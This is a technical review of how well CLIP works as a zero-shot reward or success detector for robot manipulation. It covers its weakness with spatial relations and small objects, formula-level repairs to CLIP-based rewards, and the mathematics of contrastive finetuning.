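A perfectly realistic image can still show something that CLIP has rarely seen. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in large training datasets. They compared the counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models and found a trend of the form

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ n

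where n is the number of training examples that contain the concept in both image and caption. If b were 10 percentage points, for instance, each further 10 points would take ten times as many examples, and 30 points would take a thousand times as many. The trend remained after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests.

The relationship between a concept's frequency and CLIP's accuracy holds on average but is a poor guide to individual objects. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found only a weak correlation between the two across ImageNet's categories, and CLIP recognised some rare categories well. The two results are compatible because Udandarao and colleagues averaged concepts of similar frequency before drawing their curves, which smooths out differences between individual concepts.

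*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on images of objects that had each appeared in the training data, but never together. The frequencies of the separate objects still predicted performance. This suggests CLIP may recognize an unfamiliar combination of common objects, such as an apple and a gray chair, though the finding concerns which objects are present, not how they are arranged. Cubes are common on the web, so the rarity of the objects alone probably doesn't explain why off-the-shelf CLIP performed near chance in the stacking scenes.

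Viewpoint can matter even when the object and the rendering stay the same. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on rendered household objects seen from many directions. It looked for unstable views, where a small camera movement changes CLIP's embedding a lot. Some of these views were just unusual, and others were "accidental" views that hide the object's shape, such as a painting seen edge-on.

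| Images | Measure | Stable views | Unusual views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered household objects | Correct category among CLIP's top five | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
| Real objects | Correct category ranked first | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |

The two rows use different objects, categories and measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how much rendering lowers accuracy. But within each row, accuracy drops sharply while the type of image stays the same. These are extreme cases, because Michalkiewicz and colleagues counted only about the least stable 3% of views as unstable. A person would also fail to recognize the object from some accidental views.

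The view from a robot's camera can easily hide whether a task succeeded. From directly above, a red cube hides the green cube under it, and better textures wouldn't reveal the stack. Cui and colleagues found that their scores for the same recording of a microwave being opened changed with the camera's position. The scores also changed when the robot's arm blocked the view, so the researchers often had to keep the arm out of the picture. If the camera is fixed, trying another position for it may take less work than making the simulator look real.

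### Descriptions unlike web captions

The kitchen experiment also points to a gap between its text goals and the captions CLIP was trained on. The goals were commands such as "open the microwave", but the wording may not be the only problem. Someone who posts a photo of a microwave has little reason to mention that its door is closed, so CLIP could learn what a microwave looks like from millions of captions and still learn little about which words describe an open or closed one.

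Web captions are also unreliable. Udandarao and colleagues found that they often omitted concepts shown in the image or mentioned concepts it didn't show. A training pair whose caption omits an object does little to teach CLIP the word for it.

This could explain how the image encoder can distinguish two states that the text encoder can't. It remains a hypothesis because Cui and colleagues didn't report results for text goals on the real video, which would have shown whether text goals fail on real images too. Rewording the description could help if the problem is an unusual phrase, but not if the training captions lacked the distinction.

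### Newer models in simulated scenes

More recent results suggest that simulated images are a smaller obstacle for newer kinds of models. *WorldGym* (2025) asked GPT-4o, a generative vision-language model, to judge from a task description and a video whether the robot had succeeded. GPT-4o recognised most successes and most failures in both real and simulated videos, with very few false positives. The simulated images evidently contained enough information to judge the tasks. GPT-4o differs from CLIP in size, training and use of video, so the result doesn't identify what CLIP was missing.

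*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which take images and instructions and output robot movements. It compared the simulator's standard look with a version that used real backgrounds and more realistic object textures. The change had only a limited effect on the categories tested, and tasks that depended on colour or shape remained easier than those that depended on emotions or other attributes. Unlike off-the-shelf CLIP, these models were trained on robot data, so they may already have adapted to much of what makes a robot scene unusual.

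Neither result settles how much realism affects CLIP's accuracy, and the texture experiments on CLIP changed several things at once. *ENACT* (2025) tests how well models follow a robot's interactions with household objects. Its design is more careful, varying image realism, the camera and the robot's appearance in separate experiments on two models, including GPT-5 mini.

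## Why are spatial relations and small objects hard for CLIP?

CLIP is good at recognising which objects are in an image but poor at telling how they are arranged. It can give "the red cube is on the green cube" and "the green cube is on the red cube" nearly the same score because both sentences use the same words, and its training rarely penalised it for ignoring word order. CLIP makes the same kind of error on real photographs, so photorealistic rendering would not fix it. Small objects are hard because CLIP shrinks every image to a low resolution, at which a peg may cover only a few pixels.

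### Why training rarely teaches the difference

Suppose one photograph in a training batch has the caption "a cat on a sofa", and the other captions are about wedding cakes and football matches. The words "cat" and "sofa" are enough to identify the right caption, so the loss can fall close to zero even if CLIP ignores which is on top. If the batch also contained "a sofa on a cat" and CLIP scored both captions equally, the loss for that image would be at least log 2, or about 0.69, but web data almost never contains such a pair.

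In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how well CLIP matches images and captions without word order. They shuffled all the words in the captions of 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned images. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50% of the images with the original captions and 34% with the shuffled ones. Word order affects the score, but CLIP can do much of this task without it.

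Captions also seldom mention positions. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) reports that common spatial prepositions such as "under" and "left of" appear in only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a web dataset used to train open versions of CLIP. The word "background" appears in 0.84%. Two CLIP models trained on LAION were tested on which of two objects was behind the other. They were right 52% of the time with captions using "behind" and 67% with captions using "in the background", where guessing would give 50%. This supports the idea that CLIP learns a relation better when captions mention it often, although "background" was the only such word the paper found.

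### Tests with coloured shapes

Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. For each image, CLIP chose among five captions, so guessing would give 20%. One test showed a single object. Another showed two objects and required CLIP to match a colour to the right shape. A third asked which shape was left of, right of, in front of or behind the other. The researchers finetuned a second CLIP on some combinations and held out others:

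| Test | Off-the-shelf, finetuning combinations | Off-the-shelf, held-out combinations | Finetuned, finetuning combinations | Finetuned, held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 94% | 92% | 99% | 79% |
| Colour and shape, two objects | 27% | 31% | 87% | 0.25% |
| Spatial relation | 27% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The 31% result is about what a model would get if it recognised colours and shapes but not which colour went with which shape. For an image of a red cube and a yellow sphere, the options might be "red cube", "red sphere", "yellow cube", "blue sphere" and "red cylinder". Such a model could rule out the last two, because nothing in the image is blue or a cylinder, but it would have to guess among the other three and would be right 33% of the time.

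Off-the-shelf CLIP's 0% on the held-out relation overstates its failure. In every error, it chose a caption with the right two shapes in the wrong arrangement. Every image in that set showed a cylinder in front of a cube, so a constant preference for captions describing the opposite arrangement is enough to produce 0%.

Finetuning helped with the combinations in the training data but failed on new ones. The finetuned CLIP probably preferred captions that had been correct during training. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Lewis and colleagues tried adjusting the scores to offset such a preference, and this did not help in the two-object test. Robot success detectors could fail in the same way, since the unseen stacking task also recombined familiar cubes. But Lewis and colleagues set a harder test, because they deliberately offered the swapped captions as alternatives.

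### The same errors in photographs

Tests on rendered shapes can't show whether CLIP struggles with spatial relations or with the look of the images. Kamath and colleagues removed that doubt by photographing household objects in 205 sets of four photos. Within a set, the objects, lighting and camera stayed almost the same and only the arrangement changed, such as a mug on, under, left of or right of a table. For each photo, CLIP had to choose among four captions that differed only in the preposition, so guessing would score 25%. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 31%, and people scored 100% on a sample. As a control, the researchers recoloured some of the objects and tested colour instead. Four versions of CLIP, including ViT-B/32, chose the right caption every time.

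Even with familiar objects in real photographs, CLIP performed near chance when only the arrangement changed. A photorealistic render might help CLIP recognise the cubes, but it would still have difficulty telling which cube is on top.

More recent models have the same weakness. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested ten image–text encoders, including three sizes of SigLIP 2, a newer model than CLIP. They paired each photograph with its mirror image and checked which one scored higher for a caption such as "a mug to the left of a plate". After correcting for any bias toward one version regardless of caption, accuracy was between 47% and 51%, where guessing gives 50%.

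Vertical relations matter more for stacking. In a search over COCO photographs, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou compared images showing the same two kinds of object, one above the other, in opposite orders. The ten encoders scored the correct image higher in 50–53% of comparisons. They did somewhat better with "on" and "under" in the household photographs, where scores ranged from 51% to 73% across encoders. CLIP-like models can therefore detect some vertical relations, but not reliably enough to provide a reward.

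### Where the information is lost

CLIP's image embeddings often contain information that its score doesn't reflect. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP rendered scenes with two objects and asked it to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. It was right 56% of the time with simple shapes and 50% with animals. They then trained a linear classifier, which can only weight and add up the numbers in an embedding, to name the colour of a given object. The classifier was right 95–96% of the time using only image embeddings, even for combinations missing from its training data, and almost perfect using text embeddings. Each encoder had encoded which colour went with which object, but the two had not learned to represent this in matching ways.

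That finding concerns colours, and stacking two cubes is a different problem. Swapping them changes neither colour nor shape, only position. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, offer a clue to why position is harder. They found that CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object:

f(image) ≈ u(red cube) + u(green cube)

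A sum of object vectors doesn't depend on their order. If the embedding were exactly such a sum, red on green and green on red would have identical embeddings, and no caption could match one better than the other. The sum explained 78% of the variation in embeddings of rendered shapes, and 83% when each object's vector could also depend on its place in the pair. So the embedding is mostly a list of objects, but it also contains some other information.

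To find where CLIP loses information about position, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two objects on a plain background and moved them around each other in quarter turns. A classifier using CLIP's final embedding could tell almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other. But for nine of the ten encoders, it did little better than chance at identifying which object was where. The encoders' separate features for each part of the image still contained this information, and a fixed rule applied to them identified all four arrangements with 81–99% accuracy. For these images, the encoder lost the information when it combined those features into one embedding.

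In the household photographs, a trained classifier could recover the left–right relation from CLIP's final embedding with 77–99% accuracy, but no ordinary caption could. In cluttered photographs, the classifier failed too. How much a detector could recover from CLIP's embedding may therefore depend on how crowded the robot's table is. *Sophon* (2026) found that the middle layers of two other image encoders supported about 85% accuracy on direction, matching CLIP. One of them, DINOv2, was trained without any text, so image encoders seem to pick up direction whether or not captions describe it.

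### Do larger models or harder captions help?

Making the models larger has done little to improve their accuracy on spatial relations. In the household photographs, the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 26%, below ViT-B/32's 31%, and the largest SigLIP 2 scored 50% on the mirror test. Newer models have improved on broader tests of caption understanding. *Long Story Short* (2025) reports strong results for the original SigLIP on Winoground, which uses captions with the same words in different orders. But those tests mix many kinds of difference, so a model can improve on them while still guessing about left and right.

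A more direct remedy is to put the missing captions into training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues finetuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO with a swapped version of each caption as a wrong answer, a "hard negative", and added similar-looking images to each batch. They called the result NegCLIP. To measure the effect of the hard negatives, they also finetuned a CLIP on COCO without them. The test was to choose between "the X is on the Y" and "the Y is on the X", and the same for other relations, with chance at 50%:

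| Relation | CLIP | Finetuned without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 52% | 58% | 86% |
| On top of | 43% | 58% | 75% |
| Above | 48% | 54% | 60% |
| Under | 64% | 54% | 43% |
| Behind | 56% | 34% | 29% |
| To the left of | 49% | 50% | 50% |

The gains for "on" and "on top of" may not carry over to a stacking detector, because the wrong caption in such tests is often absurd, like a table on a cup, and a model can reject it without using the image. Lewis and colleagues point to evidence that some examples in this benchmark have that flaw. "The cup is to the left of the plate" is as plausible as the reverse, and NegCLIP gained almost nothing on that relation. Stacking two coloured cubes is similar, since neither order is more natural. In the household photographs, where every arrangement appears equally often, NegCLIP scored 34%, only 3 points above the original CLIP. *No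 Hard Negatives Required* (2026) also calls a later benchmark of this kind, SugarCrepe, "hackable". Its SigLIP model, finetuned without hard negatives, beat NegCLIP on a more trustworthy successor to SugarCrepe.

More data has not solved the problem. Kamath and colleagues finetuned CLIP on 4 million web images whose captions contained prepositions, with the opposite preposition as a hard negative. The model could narrow the options to the two opposing captions but never learned to choose consistently between them. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch, some on captions that always stated a true spatial relation. Their average accuracy on left and right was 50%. Three attempts at finetuning on 256,000 pairs gave 49–52%.

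Despite these failures, a model with separate image and text encoders may still be able to learn the difference. Uselis and colleagues trained such models from scratch on synthetic scenes, and the models learned to match colours and shapes in new combinations when the training data included enough combinations. The failed attempts also all aimed to teach the relation in general. Finetuning for a single scene with a fixed camera and three cubes is a much narrower task, and it may succeed where they did not.

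### When an object fits inside one patch

The 49 patches of CLIP ViT-B/32 are each 32 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a 2-centimetre peg in one of their simulated tasks is about 7 pixels wide at this size. A square of 7 by 7 pixels covers 49 of a patch's 1,024 pixels, or about 5%, and 0.1% of the whole image. If it lands at a random position, the chance that it falls entirely inside one patch is

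(26/32)² ≈ 66%

because 26 of the 32 possible starting positions along each side keep it from crossing into the next patch.

The encoder turns each image patch into a single vector before it compares patches. If a peg fits inside one patch, its pixels affect that patch's vector, but the encoder can't locate the peg by comparing patches. A slight movement of the peg also changes only a small part of the patch's content.

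At the same scale, a pixel covers about 3 millimetres. ManiSkill's 4-centimetre cubes would be 14 pixels wide, and a stack of two would be 28 pixels tall, shorter than one patch. The simulator's 5-millimetre tolerance for the height of the upper cube would be less than 2 pixels. A cube hovering just above another could look almost the same to CLIP as one resting on it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using an encoder such as ViT-B/16, which divides the image into a finer grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, but the peg is still only 7 pixels wide. A more realistic render doesn't add pixels either, because CLIP shrinks the image before encoding it. In their tests, CLIP's score changed little for both peg insertion and cube stacking, which fits the resolution argument. But the tasks differ in more than object size, so these results don't measure how much resolution matters.

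Low resolution can't explain the spatial errors on its own. In the photographs that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used, each object filled at least a quarter of the original image's width and height, and CLIP was still near chance on most spatial relations.

### Separating what from where

If CLIP can locate a red block but can't identify what it is resting on, a separate program can determine the spatial relation. *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell) uses CLIP to find each object and simple geometry to name the relation, then trains a reward model on the resulting captions.

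The system starts with images of a simulated arm moving at random. For each object name, such as "red block", it computes a heatmap of the image regions that most affect CLIP's score and takes the brightest point as the object's position. Rules then turn the positions into a caption. Object 1 is "on top of" object 2 if

|x₁ − x₂| < ε₁ and y₂ < y₁ < y₂ + ε₂

where x is the horizontal position, y is the height in the image, and ε₁ and ε₂ are small tolerances. In words, the objects must line up horizontally, and object 1 must be higher, but not by much. "In front of" and "behind" need a second camera at the side.

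The researchers then trained a CLIP-style model on these images and captions with the usual contrastive loss. During robot learning, the reward was 1 if the goal sentence scored higher than the alternatives and 0 otherwise. The method required no manual image labeling, but someone had to supply the object names and write the rules.

The reward was tested on pushing one puck close to another, stacking a yellow block on a red one, and placing a yellow block to the right of a red one. Robots that used plain CLIP's score as the reward failed at all three tasks. In one sequence of images, the score rose as a blue object approached a yellow one, then dropped at the closest point, where it should have been highest. With the new reward model, the robots learned as well as they did with a reward computed from the simulator's true coordinates. The results are averages of three runs per task, with movement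 restricted to a plane.

The researchers also trained one policy on recordings from 18 tasks with red, green and yellow blocks, then gave it 18 tasks involving a blue block it had never seen. It achieved the goal for an average of 22 of 100 time steps, compared with 30 on the training tasks and 15 for a policy that received no instruction. This experiment tested the policy on a new colour, but not the reward model.

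The approach still depends on CLIP finding the objects. CLIP found the blocks in these scenes, while a standard object detector without further training missed them. But the heatmap comes from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 CLIP, which for a 224-pixel image has the same coarse 7-by-7 grid as ViT-B/32's patches. The heatmap can separate two large blocks more easily than it can show whether a peg is in its hole.

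## How far can CLIP be improved without training it?

Researchers can make CLIP's score less noisy and easier to threshold without training it, but there is little evidence that they can make it distinguish arrangements it otherwise confuses. Most fixes keep the embeddings and change the formula that turns them into a reward. Switching to a larger CLIP changes the embeddings and had the largest measured effect, but on a simulated humanoid, not a robot arm. The newest fix uses a few demonstrations to rewrite the task description, but its published tests use a generative vision-language model instead of CLIP.

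### Subtracting a neutral description

An image embedding reflects everything in the picture, and most of that has nothing to do with the task. When Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, plotted CLIP's embeddings of five Meta-World tasks seen from three camera positions, the points clustered by camera and not by task. Goal-baseline regularization tries to remove such irrelevant content. It is the correction that Rocamonde and colleagues applied to the textured mountain in 2023, and it needs a second sentence describing the scene without the goal. For "a humanoid robot kneeling", this baseline is "a humanoid robot". The reward is

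R = 1 − ½‖α proj_L(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

Here s, g and b are the embeddings of the current frame, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, all scaled to length one. In earlier formulas, s was a score. L is the line through b and g, and proj_L(s) is the point on that line closest to s. As before, α sets the strength of the correction.

At α = 0 the projection drops out, and the formula gives back the cosine reward:

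R = 1 − ½‖s − g‖² = 1 − ½(1 + 1 − 2 s·g) = s·g

To see what a larger α does, split the difference s − g into a part of length p along the line and a part of length q at right angles to it. The reward is then

R = 1 − ½(p² + (1 − α)²q²)

Raising α reduces the penalty for q, the component that doesn't lie along the direction from baseline to goal, until only p counts at α = 1.

Suppose that g = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The two sentences differ only in the first number, so only the first number of an image embedding measures progress from baseline to goal. Two invented frames then get these rewards:

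| Frame | Embedding s | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task finished | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Task unfinished | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Plain cosine similarity scores the unfinished frame higher because the finished one differs from the goal in irrelevant ways. At α = 0.5, the finished frame scores higher. This correction works only because the first number differs between the two frames. If it were 0.6 for both, both frames would get a reward of 1 at α = 1.

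Rocamonde and colleagues measured the gain from regularization by correlating CLIP's rewards with a person's yes/no labels for kneeling. Regularization improved the correlation for all four sizes of CLIP they tried, especially the small ones, but it did not clearly help the humanoid learn postures. The humanoid learned its five successful postures without regularization (α = 0). On the three postures it had failed to master, α = 0.2 made no clear difference, and 0.4 and 0.6 made the results worse.

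Zhou and colleagues applied the same projection to both the sentences and the images in eight Meta-World manipulation tasks. When they removed it, the robot learned more slowly but ended up equally successful. They had finetuned CLIP's image encoder first, so their result shows what the projection adds to a finetuned model. The image version of the projection also needs a picture of the finished task or of each intermediate stage.

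### Comparing with the first frame

Another way to remove the background is to compare each frame with the start of the episode, as Cui and colleagues did in 2022. Their scores did better than scores from raw embeddings for both image and text goals. With text goals, however, they still found no more finished frames in the simulated kitchen than random choice did, so subtracting the start did not fix the poor match between frames and text. Text goals also limit the method to tasks where success visibly changes something other than an object's position, such as opening a microwave. This excludes moving a cube from beside another cube to the top of it.

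*Reward-Zero* keeps the goal sentence and adds a penalty for resembling the first frame:

Φ = 0.7 × (similarity to the goal sentence) − 0.3 × (similarity to the first frame)

Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP ViT-B/32 with captioning pipelines on their six ManiSkill episodes. In these pipelines, a generative model describes each frame in words, and a text encoder compares the description with the goal. CLIP got 13 of 18 forward steps correct (72%), only one more than the best captioning pipelines (67%), but it was about 400 times faster.

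The penalty also makes the benchmark easier to pass. The first frame has a similarity of 1 to itself, so any visible change raises the second term, even if the robot has knocked the cube off the table. If the similarity falls to 0.95, Φ rises by 0.015, the same increase as from a 0.021 rise in the score for the goal sentence. Six of the 18 steps start from the first frame. If the penalty alone decided those six, CLIP got 7 of the other 12 right, close to the 6 expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues did not report results without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

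In a further experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk to a target using a hand-made reward plus the CLIP signal. Over 2 million training steps, it succeeded more often than with the hand-made reward alone, and training was more stable. This is evidence that CLIP can supplement a good reward, at least for walking, but it doesn't show that CLIP can replace one, because the hand-made reward guided the robot throughout.

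The full reward also includes a bonus meant to switch on near completion, at a suggested threshold of Φ = 0.7. The similarity between two texts might reach that level, but CLIP's image–text scores are far too low. For example, a score of 0.30 for the goal and a similarity of 0.80 to the first frame give Φ = −0.03. Anyone reusing the method with CLIP should check whether the bonus ever switches on.

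### Comparing with other descriptions

Baumli and colleagues turn CLIP's score into a probability by comparing the goal with alternatives drawn at random from tasks that are possible in the environment. They keep the list of alternatives fixed during training because changing it could give the same frame different rewards.

Their 2023 agents learned from this reward alone, in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone. The true reward on goals held out from training rose along with the CLIP reward. CLIP still overestimated success, but they did not see the true reward fall while CLIP's kept rising. They did not test the reward without the alternatives, so the experiments show that the method works as a whole but don't measure how much the comparison contributes.

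The choice of alternatives matters a great deal for stacking. Suppose a frame scores 0.270 for "the red cube is on the green cube" and 0.240 for each of two sentences about other objects. With a temperature of 0.01, the goal's probability is

1 / (1 + 2e⁻³) ≈ 0.91

Adding "the green cube is on the red cube" to the list, with a score of 0.269, lowers the probability to about 0.50. With only the easy alternatives, the detector would have accepted the frame at a threshold of 0.8, whichever cube was on top. The reversed sentence prevents a false positive if the order is wrong, but it also makes the detector miss a real success. The comparison reveals that CLIP can't distinguish the two stacks but doesn't correct the problem.

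This approach is similar to goal-baseline regularization, although their formulas look different. At α = 1, the regularized reward depends on the frame only through s·g − s·b, the frame's score for the goal minus its score for the baseline. A softmax over the goal and one alternative depends on the same difference if the alternative is the baseline sentence. The two methods then rank frames in the same order as long as this difference stays below 1 − g·b.

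### Using a larger model

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid to kneel with four different CLIP models:

| Model | Success rate for kneeling |
|---|---|
| RN50 | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 0% |
| ViT-H-14 | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 100% |

The last model was the largest CLIP model available to the public at the time. The reward's agreement with human labels improved smoothly with model size, but the success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between the last two models. A small improvement in a detector can therefore determine whether a robot learns, and it is hard to predict where that will happen. The jump was observed for one posture, with two training runs per model. RN50 was also trained on different data from the other three models, so only the comparison among those three comes close to isolating the effect of size.

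Baumli and colleagues found a more gradual benefit from model size in the simulated house. Increasing the model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved the precision–recall curves, and the agents trained with the better detectors earned more true reward.

Results for manipulation are less encouraging. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added the score from ViT-H-14, a CLIP model with 986 million parameters, to the ordinary reward for ten Meta-World tasks. Average success was 47%, compared with 44% for the ordinary reward alone. With only five runs per task, this 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. Results were better with the CLIP score for hammering, pushing an object past a wall and unplugging a peg, but worse for two other pushing tasks and for pulling an object with a stick. To save computing time, Luo and colleagues trained a separate model to predict CLIP's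 scores instead of computing them at every step, which may have made the scores less accurate.

Adding a CLIP score can also make performance much worse. When Luo and colleagues added one for a humanoid learning to run, the average return fell from 648 to 15 out of a possible 1,000. They argue that scoring single images rewards the humanoid for repeating the pose that looks most like running instead of alternating its legs. A larger image model would have the same problem.

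Size has done even less for relations: on the household photographs, ViT-L/14 did no better than the much smaller ViT-B/32.

### Rewriting the instruction

The easiest change is to reword the sentence that describes the goal. Baumli and colleagues compared four ways of describing the goal of opening an Android app. Agents learned better from descriptions of the result, such as "Screenshot of Gmail on Android", than from commands such as "Open Gmail".

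*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) presents Demo2Reward, a method that automates the search for a better wording. Its reward model is Qwen3-VL-8B, a generative vision-language model that takes five frames and an instruction and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. The model's weights stay fixed, but the method needs three demonstrations of the task in simulation or ten on a real robot, with every step labeled for whether the task is complete.

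The method cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive steps. A second Qwen model receives the current instruction, one labelled demonstration, the error rates and five clips that the detector got wrong, and writes a new instruction. The new version replaces the old one if it has a higher value of

(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes detected)

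Because of the small weight of 0.01, false positives lower the score far more than false negatives do. An instruction that leads the detector to reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search ten times, with 100 rewrites each, and keep the best result.

| Task | False positives, before → after | Successes detected, before → after | Balanced accuracy, before → after |
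|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% | 87% → 84% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% | 48% → 57% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% | 50% → 71% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% | 66% → 53% |

The zeros in the second column are weaker evidence than they look because they come from the same three demonstrations that the method used to choose the instruction. Those demonstrations all end in success, so the "failures" are their earlier stages, and none shows a can in the wrong container.

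How well the robots learn is a better test. With the new instructions, policies did better on both the can task and the square-nut task, even though balanced accuracy had fallen on both. In Meta-World, success rates rose by up to 40%. After about 100 episodes, a real arm putting a lid on a pot had a success rate 20% higher than with the original instruction, and did about as well as with a hand-made success check. Gumbsch and colleagues also tried a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the detector on two tasks and found no substantial improvement.

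Some of the new instructions add conditions missing from the original. For the can, the gripper must have let go and the arm must be still. Others are worded to match how the simulator looks to the model. One describes a blue stick as red, and another says a mug is correctly placed only if a small green dot is visible near the coffee machine. Such cues may fail when the camera or the scene changes, a kind of overfitting that Gumbsch and colleagues warn about.

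Little of this transfers directly to CLIP, because CLIP compresses the whole text into one embedding and has no separate step for checking a list of conditions. A simpler version would try many short descriptions and keep the one that best separates labelled frames. This might find better words for an oddly drawn object, but it is less promising for relations, since Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found no ordinary caption that recovered left and right from CLIP's embeddings. Using three labelled demonstrations also means the task is no longer one without examples.

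### Which errors can these repairs fix?

An unfamiliar rendering style may lower CLIP's scores for all sentences by a similar amount, in which case comparing sentences cancels the shift. It may instead make the objects hard to recognise, which comparing sentences can't fix. The plain MountainCar drawing seems to have this second problem, because Rocamonde and colleagues could not train a successful agent on it even with regularization.

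The limit is stricter for relations between objects. CLIP's embeddings of two opposite stacks, such as red on blue and blue on red, are probably very similar, and a formula that magnifies the small difference between them can also magnify the noise.

| Repair | Unfamiliar renders | Spatial relations | Sharper signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral description | Only if CLIP recognises the objects | No measured gain | Yes, mostly for small models |
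| First frame | Removes a constant background | Unsuited to changes of position | Likely, but can reward any change |
| Alternative descriptions | Cancels shifts shared by all sentences | Can reveal confusion but not resolve it | Yes, if the scores are in the right order |
| Larger CLIP | Not tested separately | Little or no gain | Yes |
| Rewritten instruction | Can match how objects look to the model | Promising for generative models, doubtful for CLIP | Yes, with labelled demonstrations |

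Zhou and colleagues directly tested what better formulas can achieve without training. They kept their projection and filter for low scores, but replaced the finetuned image encoder with the original one. Results got worse in Meta-World, and much worse in a second simulator with a different robot arm and look.

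## What does finetuning change, and how much data does it take?

Finetuning spreads CLIP's scores apart, so one threshold can separate right descriptions from wrong ones. In a simulated stacking scene, about 1,000 automatically labelled images were enough to make CLIP a usable detector, but only for objects that appeared in those images. The same network does much worse without web pretraining, when it starts from random weights and trains only on a few thousand robot recordings.

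### One batch of finetuning

A common way to finetune CLIP is to continue with the contrastive loss from its pretraining. Written out in full, this symmetric loss has one term for each image and one for each caption. For a batch of N pairs,

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ { log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ] + log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ] }

As before, sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i to caption j, and τ is the temperature.

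Suppose a batch contains three pairs, with the correct caption for each frame on the diagonal. The scores are invented.

| What the frame shows | "Green cube on blue cube" | "Blue cube on red cube" | "Robot grasping red cube" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green cube on blue cube | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Blue cube on red cube | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Robot grasping red cube | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

At τ = 0.01, the scores in the second row become probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. CLIP gives the highest probability to a wrong caption and 0.260 to the correct one, so the loss for this row is −log 0.260, or about 1.35. The other rows have losses of 0.76 and 0.55. The three columns have losses of 1.35, 0.76 and 0.55, so the average over both directions is 0.89. If all nine scores were equal, the average loss would be log 3, or about 1.10.

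Training changes the weights of both encoders to lower this number. Within a row, the slope of the loss with respect to a wrong caption's score is proportional to that caption's probability. In the second row, training therefore pushes down the score of "green cube on blue cube" about 20 times as hard as that of "robot grasping red cube". CLIP learns most from the wrong captions to which it assigns the highest probability, so what it learns depends on which captions are in the same batch.

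The temperature affects how far apart the scores end up. If both wrong captions score d below the right one, the loss for the row is

log(1 + 2e^(−d/τ))

At τ = 0.01, a gap of 0.05 reduces the loss to 0.013, so a wider gap gains little. At τ = 0.07, the same loss requires a gap of 0.35. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* started the temperature at 0.07 and did not let training lower it below 0.01. Two models finetuned on the same images can therefore produce scores on different scales, and each needs its own threshold.

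### When captions repeat

OpenAI pretrained CLIP in batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, and web captions are varied enough that most captions in a batch are unique. A robot dataset may contain only a handful of different captions. If it has K equally common captions, each pair in a batch of N shares its caption with (N − 1)/K others on average. With two captions and a batch of 64, that is about half the batch.

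This conflicts with the loss, which counts only the diagonal as correct and so treats any other matching image–caption pairs as wrong. Suppose the third pair in the example were another picture of a green cube on a blue one. The batch would then contain the same caption twice. Both copies would have the same embedding and therefore the same score, so the copy on the diagonal couldn't get a probability above ½. The loss for that image couldn't fall below log 2, or about 0.69, however good the model was. With k copies the minimum is log k, which is about 3.5 for 32 copies.

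Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Label Space*, proposed counting every pair with the same label as correct. If P(i) is the set of pairs in the batch that share image i's label, the loss for that image becomes

−(1/|P(i)|) Σₖ log [ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where k runs over P(i). If every caption is unique, this is CLIP's original loss. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a loss of this kind for batches with ten images from each of 200 classes.

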